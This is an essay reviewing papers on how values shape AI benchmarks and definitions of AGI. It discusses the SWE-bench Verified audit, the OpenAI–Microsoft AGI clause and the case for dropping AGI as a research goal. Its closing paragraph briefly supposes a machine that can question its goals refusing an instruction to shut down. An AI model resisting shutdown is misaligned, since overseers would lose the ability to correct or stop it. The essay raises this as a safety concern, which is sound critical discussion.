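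Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health and open-mindedness are also thick concepts. When we call someone open-minded, we describe how they respond to new evidence and praise them for it. People who disagree about whether musical talent is part of intelligence may agree on every fact about musicians but differ over which abilities deserve praise.

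The comparison relies on *Situated knowledge and the interplay of value judgments and evidence* (2002) by Elizabeth Anderson, whose work challenges the idea that science is or should be neutral about social and political values. In IQ research, values help determine which abilities count, which outcomes a test should predict and which questions are worth asking, but evidence still determines the answers. For example, whether teachers' low expectations reduce Black students' later scores is an empirical question, but researchers who take the existing hierarchy for granted may never ask it.

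Some psychologists hope to avoid values by defining intelligence statistically. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a hidden general factor, *g*, to explain this. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level of ability, so researchers still have to decide how to divide up more specific abilities such as memory. They also cite a worry that *g* might change with the choice of tests. That worry looks weak, because Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research in which different sets of tests gave versions of *g* that correlated above 0.95. They argue more convincingly that correlations can't determine how much *g* should matter to a school or an employer.

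### Choosing and weighting tasks

GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE were influential benchmarks meant to track progress toward general language understanding. SuperGLUE combines eight tasks and averages the results into one score. No benchmark can test every use of language, and critics had already argued that SuperGLUE's designers chose its tasks largely for convenience. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li contrast SuperGLUE with HELM, a 2022 benchmark whose designers openly treated the choice of what to test as a matter of values. HELM covers a range of socially important uses, including detecting toxic language, and reports several metrics besides accuracy. Its designers list what they left out and expect to revise the benchmark.

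A single benchmark score requires choosing both the tasks and how much weight each one gets, and weighting them equally is also a choice. Suppose model A scores 90 at answering questions and 60 at detecting toxic comments, while model B scores 70 and 78. With equal weights, A wins by 75 to 74. If detecting toxic comments gets 60% of the weight, B wins by 74.8 to 72. A stays ahead only if question answering gets more than about 47% of the weight. More testing would make the four scores more precise but couldn't determine the weights.

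Weights usually matter less than this example suggests, because language models have something like *g*, the general factor in human intelligence. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer got 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and 77% after removing the general improvement over time. On four benchmarks, the figure fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four later ones. This could mean that models are specializing, but four models are far too few to tell.

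So someone choosing between an old model and a much better new one can mostly ignore the weights. They matter when comparing models that perform similarly, which is what people use leaderboards for. The general factor also depends on what researchers chose to test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models on HELM that found several factors, including comprehension and reasoning. None of these studies provides evidence about abilities that no benchmark covers.

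### Choosing a standard of validity

Researchers often test a model on held-back examples from the same dataset as its training data. This checks only internal validity, or whether the model can handle more data of the same kind. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for, or relates to, things outside the test. A test can have external validity by agreeing with other accepted measures, predicting later outcomes or matching performance in real settings, and a benchmark can do well on one of these and badly on another.

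Defenders of IQ tests often point out that scores predict health, education and success at work. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li observe that this counts in the tests' favor because people care about those outcomes. Benchmark designers also have to choose which outcomes a score should predict, and this is not a factual question, even though whether the score predicts them is. A dataset of toxic comments that reflects one country's idea of an insult may be fine for a website there but poor for a global one.

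### Path dependence in testing

Benchmark results can be self-fulfilling, because designs that score badly attract less money and fall further behind. Similarly, if a school gives more resources to children with high IQ scores, those children will probably do better later, and the test will seem to have predicted it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite a count in which seven of eight GLUE tasks involved matching sequences, and ask how much this helped transformers, which are good at sequences. They don't have an answer. The vision example from 2022 is stronger evidence, because researchers improved the older design and retested it.

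The parallel with IQ is also imperfect. A test that holds a child back does the child an injustice, but an architecture cannot be wronged, and neglecting it does harm only if people later end up with worse systems. Benchmarks can affect people more directly when they contain social categories. If software classifies faces by gender, people may change how they look so that it classifies them correctly, and the differences between the categories will then be sharper in future training data.

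Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li leave open whether we should compare models as they are or as they would be after equal investment. The answer seems to depend on who is comparing them. A company that needs a model today should compare existing ones, but a research funder has good reason to consider how good neglected designs could become.

### Recommendations and the place of neutrality

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li want benchmark designers to document the values behind their choices so users can pick tests that suit their purposes. They want ethics reviewers at conferences to consider tasks, validity and path dependence as well as misuse and the treatment of human subjects. They also suggest that conferences publish lists of papers that handle these issues well and that funders support less popular approaches. They admit that little is known about how ethics review changes researchers' behavior.

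Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept nearly all of the strongest reply to their argument, which is that a benchmark can be useful and perfectly objective once we fix its purpose. For example, a hospital that wants software to transcribe doctors' notes can count the errors, and two engineers with opposite politics will get the same number. They think that after we settle the background choices, only epistemic values should guide the assessment, so nobody may adjust a score to favor a preferred model or cause. But they deny that we can choose the purpose without making value judgments. The reply therefore works well for the hospital but badly for a test of "general language understanding", where designers haven't said which uses of language matter most.

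Their claim is also easier to establish than it sounds, because they define ethical values broadly. Under their definition, even a company that chooses weights to maximize profit is making an ethical choice, and few people would deny that benchmarks are value-laden in that sense. The claim is still useful because designers often leave the choice unstated.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model has to change a project's code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after engineers checked 1,699 problems and removed the bad ones. It became a standard measure of progress, but OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026.

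OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests rejected working code because it lacked a particular function name that the problem never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, which would limit honest solutions to a score of about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%. Models from several companies could also recall some of the problems or their solutions from training. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

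OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later retracted the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best models' score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so the top score must include some broken tasks. Models could pass broken tasks partly because some of the tests accepted incomplete work.

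This case bears mainly on the paper's claims about validity. A high score was no longer good evidence of skill at real programming, and a widely used benchmark had stayed influential despite its defects. The case gives little support to the claim about choosing tasks. If anything, it supports the reply about fixed purposes, because OpenAI didn't need an ethical premise to show that a test which rejects working code is a bad test of coding. Deciding how many bad tasks are tolerable does require a value judgment. OpenAI uses such results to help decide whether its models are safe to deploy, and an error rate that would be harmless in a ranking of coding assistants could be unacceptable for that purpose.

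## The case against AGI as the goal of AI research: the papers of 2024 and 2025

People who define AGI decide what to value in models that don't exist yet, much as benchmark designers do for existing models. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that definitions of AGI are value-laden for two reasons. The first is that intelligence is a thick concept, so calling a machine intelligent partly means approving of what it does. The second is that any goal for technology depends on a view about what is worth building.

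Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart belonged to a larger group that was writing a position paper on AGI, but the lack of an agreed meaning for the term was hindering the work. The three therefore wrote a separate paper on its definitions in 2024, and the larger group published the position paper in 2025.

### What the definitions disagree about

Some definitions of AGI are economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, counts for little under these definitions.

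Definitions also differ on whether AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine could go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put this on a list of five tasks and said AGI would have to manage at least three. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, omits physical tasks without explaining why. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this odd, because Morris's group wants tasks that researchers can measure and physical tasks are no harder to measure than mental ones.

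Even people who consider only mental tasks rank them differently. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, though models then were bad at arithmetic and often got facts wrong. Marcus considered arithmetic and logic essential. Models have since become very good at mathematics, so this dispute is less pressing, but someone still has to choose which abilities matter most.

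Most accounts of AGI require generality, as the name suggests. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term, wants a system that generalizes well across goals and contexts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doesn't think a machine needs general intelligence to match or surpass human performance.

Another question in defining AGI is whether it matters how the machine works. John Searle used "strong AI" for the view, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Morris's group defines AGI only by what a system can do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider this choice value-laden because it influences which research gets funded. But in a footnote they also argue, without relying on ethical values, that a definition shouldn't settle in advance whether a machine needs humanlike processes to get humanlike results, because that is an open empirical question. So at least one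 of the choices in their taxonomy may have a good epistemic answer.

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues look for a machine version of the general factor *g*. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that factor analysis, the statistical method for finding *g*, can't identify which of several possible causes produced the correlations between test scores. This objection still applies to the strong general factor that researchers found in benchmark scores in 2026. Developers with more computing power and better data probably improve their models at most tasks at once, which alone would produce a general factor.

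Definitions also differ on who or what is intelligent. François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of reasoning puzzles for AI, tests one system at a time. Bostrom also counts the collective intelligence of firms, countries and humanity. Blair Attard-Frost goes further and defines intelligence as value-dependent performance in a particular setting, which includes the other people there and whoever is measuring. They also differ on measurability. Morris's group insists on it, but nobody knows how to measure the combined intelligence of humanity.

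Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this definition, a machine that is very good at filling the world with paperclips is highly intelligent, even if that goal is worthless. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that we could instead count the ability to judge goals as part of intelligence. Builders who took that view might make machines that can object to their instructions.

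### Why "Levels of AGI" isn't neutral

"Levels of AGI" looks like an exception to this, because Morris's group says it wants a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. The paper rates systems on performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks they can do). The group took the idea from the levels engineers use to grade self-driving cars.

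Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that one scale may not suit all three purposes. A good scale for assessing risk must reflect which risks matter most, and someone worried about human extinction would design it differently from someone worried about biased hiring software. Morris's group rejects Suleyman's test partly because it might introduce alignment risks, meaning that a system might pursue goals its makers didn't intend. This reason is sensible but has little to do with clear communication. Similarly, the group wants to include tasks that people value for reasons besides money, even if those tasks are harder to measure.

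The self-driving scale has attracted similar criticism. Debbie Hopkins and Tim Schwanen argued that it promotes a single future for transport, in which experts lead the way to automation. A scale can do this and still be useful, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They show that "Levels of AGI" isn't neutral, but not that it is a bad scale.

### Who should choose

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people whom AI will affect to help decide what kinds of machine intelligence are worth building. Their main reason is legitimacy, since the people who define AGI mostly have a lot of power over the technology and those it is most likely to harm have little say. They also adapt the argument from inductive risk, reasoning that if accepting a definition could have serious social effects, social values should influence whether we accept it.

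In 2023 Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li asked benchmark designers to document their values. The 2024 paper is more pessimistic about transparency. It draws on Ahmed Elabbar's work on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of the summary for policymakers. Elabbar argues that telling people about the value choices in such a report doesn't help them much, because they would need specialist knowledge to work out how other choices would have changed the report.

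The proposed remedy is participation, though not a referendum on every issue. Elected representatives could work alongside experts, as could citizens' assemblies, where a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues connect this to John Dewey's idea that democracy is a form of intelligence because it lets people discover and correct mistakes. Elizabeth Anderson's example is community forestry in India and Nepal. Women used the forests most, but forestry groups often allowed only one member per household and met when women were busy with housework. Excluding women made the groups less effective as well as less fair.

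This is good evidence that leaving out knowledgeable people can make decisions worse. It is less clear that the evidence applies to AGI, because the public has no comparable experience of it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't describe an assembly that has successfully set a goal for a research field.

### Six traps

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 position paper, describes six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals. Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues think that all six exist elsewhere in AI and that talk of AGI makes them worse. Blili-Hamelin and Graziul are marked as equal lead contributors, and Hancox-Li is third of the sixteen authors.

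1. Illusion of consensus. People use the same term and assume they share a goal. The paper's example is the way news stories and company marketing repeat claims about AGI as if everybody knew what it was. By contrast, scholars of privacy and fairness openly treat those concepts as contested.
2. Supercharging bad science. Vague concepts make it easy to overstate a result. One group of researchers called it evidence of "imagination" that a model could link particular objects to a broader visual context.
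3. Presuming value-neutrality. Researchers present a goal as purely technical when it depends on social or ethical views, as in Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence".
4. Goal lottery. A field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives instead of merit. The examples include OpenAI's definition based on economic value, and the race for top benchmark scores, which bring money and prestige even when they predict little about real use.
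5. Generality debt. Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The authors list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning and cite a complaint that "holistic" benchmarks are often bundles of specific tasks that don't match what users need.
6. Normalized exclusion. Developers promise systems for everyone without involving most people or academic disciplines in setting the goals. The example is a reported agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

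The authors make three recommendations. Researchers should state their goals specifically, pursue many goals by many routes (for instance by spreading computing power more evenly among them), and involve more people in choosing goals, including users, experts from other fields and the workers who label data. The authors don't reject unifying goals in principle, and mention climate change as a case where strong consensus may be crucial. If AI researchers still want a unifying goal, the authors suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings".

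The authors also consider the view that AGI is a good goal that only needs a better definition. They admit that "Levels of AGI" avoids some of the traps and that they can't rule out a definition that avoids the rest. But they think a single grand goal conflicts with specificity and pluralism. They also think that "intelligence" and "general" will attract hype however carefully researchers define them, and that people pursuing AGI tend to lose sight of whom the technology is for.

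### Do definitions of AGI embed values?

The two papers together make three claims: that definitions of AGI embed values, that pursuing AGI makes research worse, and that the field should drop AGI as its goal. Each claim needs its own support, because the first could be true while the other two are false. Definitions of health, for example, also embed values. People disagree about whether deafness is a disorder to cure or a human difference to accommodate, and no medical test can settle the matter. Yet pursuing health doesn't seem to have damaged medicine, and hardly anyone wants doctors to give up that goal.

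The claim about values is the best supported. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, is a prominent attempt at a better definition. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marcus, a longtime critic of the field. They compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognitive ability, weighted equally. This is much more precise than the definition in OpenAI's charter, but they still had to choose the adult, the areas and the weights. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) also finds that research definitions reduce the ambiguity without removing it, and it calls companies' definitions "political instruments".

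The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft fits that description. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) explains that Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to the reporting he quotes, the $100 billion was roughly the maximum profit OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to. The definition therefore had more to do with when investors had received their full share of profits than with a machine's abilities.

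Under the clause, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, Fortune (2025) reported. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration. OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Microsoft (2026), whose announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

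This history strongly supports the claim that definitions of AGI reflect somebody's interests. It is weaker evidence that these definitions shape research. The 2025 authors write that the profit definition helps guide OpenAI's engineering decisions, but engineers can't work out what to build from a clause about when a partner's rights expire.

The claim about values can also be overstated. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous, one critic objects that general intelligence may require the ability to form new goals. Both sides accept that current language models don't form independent goals, but the people he criticizes deny that this disqualifies them. This disagreement about the definition of general intelligence could come from different values or from different theories of how minds work.

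### Does pursuing AGI make research worse?

Language models develop internal patterns that correlate with facts about the world, and so do much simpler models. In *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues observe that researchers have often linked such correlations to humanlike intelligence in language models but not in the simpler ones. If people read more into the same evidence because they expect AGI, that expectation is doing harm.

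To show that the goal of AGI makes bad science worse, the 2025 paper would need to compare papers that aim at AGI with similar papers that don't, and see which more often overstate results or fail to replicate. It doesn't make this comparison. It mostly cites problems that are common throughout machine learning and then explains why a vague goal would make them worse. The explanations are plausible, but they don't establish how large the effect is.

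The 2026 findings about SWE-bench Verified suggest that having a specific goal does little to prevent faulty tests, since many of the benchmark's tests were faulty even though its purpose was clear. But the clear purpose made those faults easier to prove than they would be in a test of AGI.

### Should the field drop the goal?

Supporters of AGI think a broad goal helps researchers work together. Sam Adams and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they wanted a common framework for collaborating and comparing results, even though they thought a complete measurement system was practically impossible. Nilsson argued for general systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, instead of a special-purpose system for each. Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives a historical reason: general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers'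 own ideas about thinking.

Recent progress mainly strengthens the case for keeping AGI as a goal. General-purpose models now write software, translate documents and prove new theorems, and their developers didn't have to build a separate system for each. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro have also risen steeply, and broken tasks probably don't explain all of the rise. These results also weaken the charge of generality debt, since leaving a tool's uses open has sometimes worked well. They don't affect the claim that definitions embed values.

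The 2025 authors could reply that building general-purpose systems is different from treating AGI as the goal of a whole field. The transformer, after all, was first designed for translation. They could also repeat the 2022 point that we can't judge neglected approaches without investing as much in them as in the dominant ones. Both replies are fair, but the second also makes it hard to show that a more pluralistic field would have done better.

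Many researchers seem to share the authors' priorities. In a poll by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits "over the direct pursuit of AGI". One of the sixteen authors cites this as support in Tech Policy Press. The poll is relevant, but few people would oppose an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and someone can rank AGI second without wanting to abandon it.

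Other reasons to give AGI less importance have nothing to do with values. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI isn't a clear threshold anyone can act on, and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over the long term. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research center at Harvard, quotes them as calling the idea of AGI as a milestone "seductive but misguided". This is an argument against planning around the day AGI arrives, and a researcher could accept it while still working toward more general systems.

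The weakest part of the 2025 paper is its proposed replacement for AGI as a goal, "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI and just as easy for companies to claim. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but he doesn't define AGI. He also wants key decisions about AI to be democratic "and not just made by AI labs". That sounds like the 2024 paper, but he doesn't offer the public a vote on whether to pursue AGI. *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that Altman's document puts less emphasis on AGI than the company's 2018 charter did, though OpenAI's policy agenda that June still opened with the term.

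There seems to be no detailed published rebuttal of the 2025 paper. The closest thing to an assessment is *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026), an audit of 191 position papers, including this one. About three-quarters of the papers mainly proposed changes to existing practice, and only one stated what evidence would undermine its position. Yang and colleagues contrast them with a hand-picked set of influential papers, most of which gave other researchers something new to build on or test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer useful warnings, but no measurement or experiment that others could build on or test. The case for keeping the term AGI out of contracts and evaluations that need precision is therefore much stronger than the case for abandoning AGI as a long-term ambition.

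### Extinction risk and safety

Neither paper estimates the probability that AI will cause human extinction or argues that the risk is negligible. The 2024 paper treats extinction as one of several concerns that could shape a definition of AGI, and refers readers to critics who think policymakers pay it too much attention. The 2025 paper warns that people project "utopian or dystopian characteristics" onto AGI to support their calls for power and resources. This criticizes how people use such predictions, but the predictions could still be right.

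A lab could also follow the recommendation to drop AGI as a goal without pausing AI development. It could keep building more powerful models for specific purposes, with many of the same dangers. Someone who fears that AI could cause human extinction might welcome the paper because it would make AGI less prestigious, or reject it because governments need a name for the systems they should prepare for.

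The 2024 paper's suggestion about machines that question their goals raises a safety problem that the paper doesn't discuss. A machine that can refuse a bad instruction can also refuse a good one, such as an instruction to shut down. Both papers present joint views, so they don't show what Hancox-Li personally thinks.
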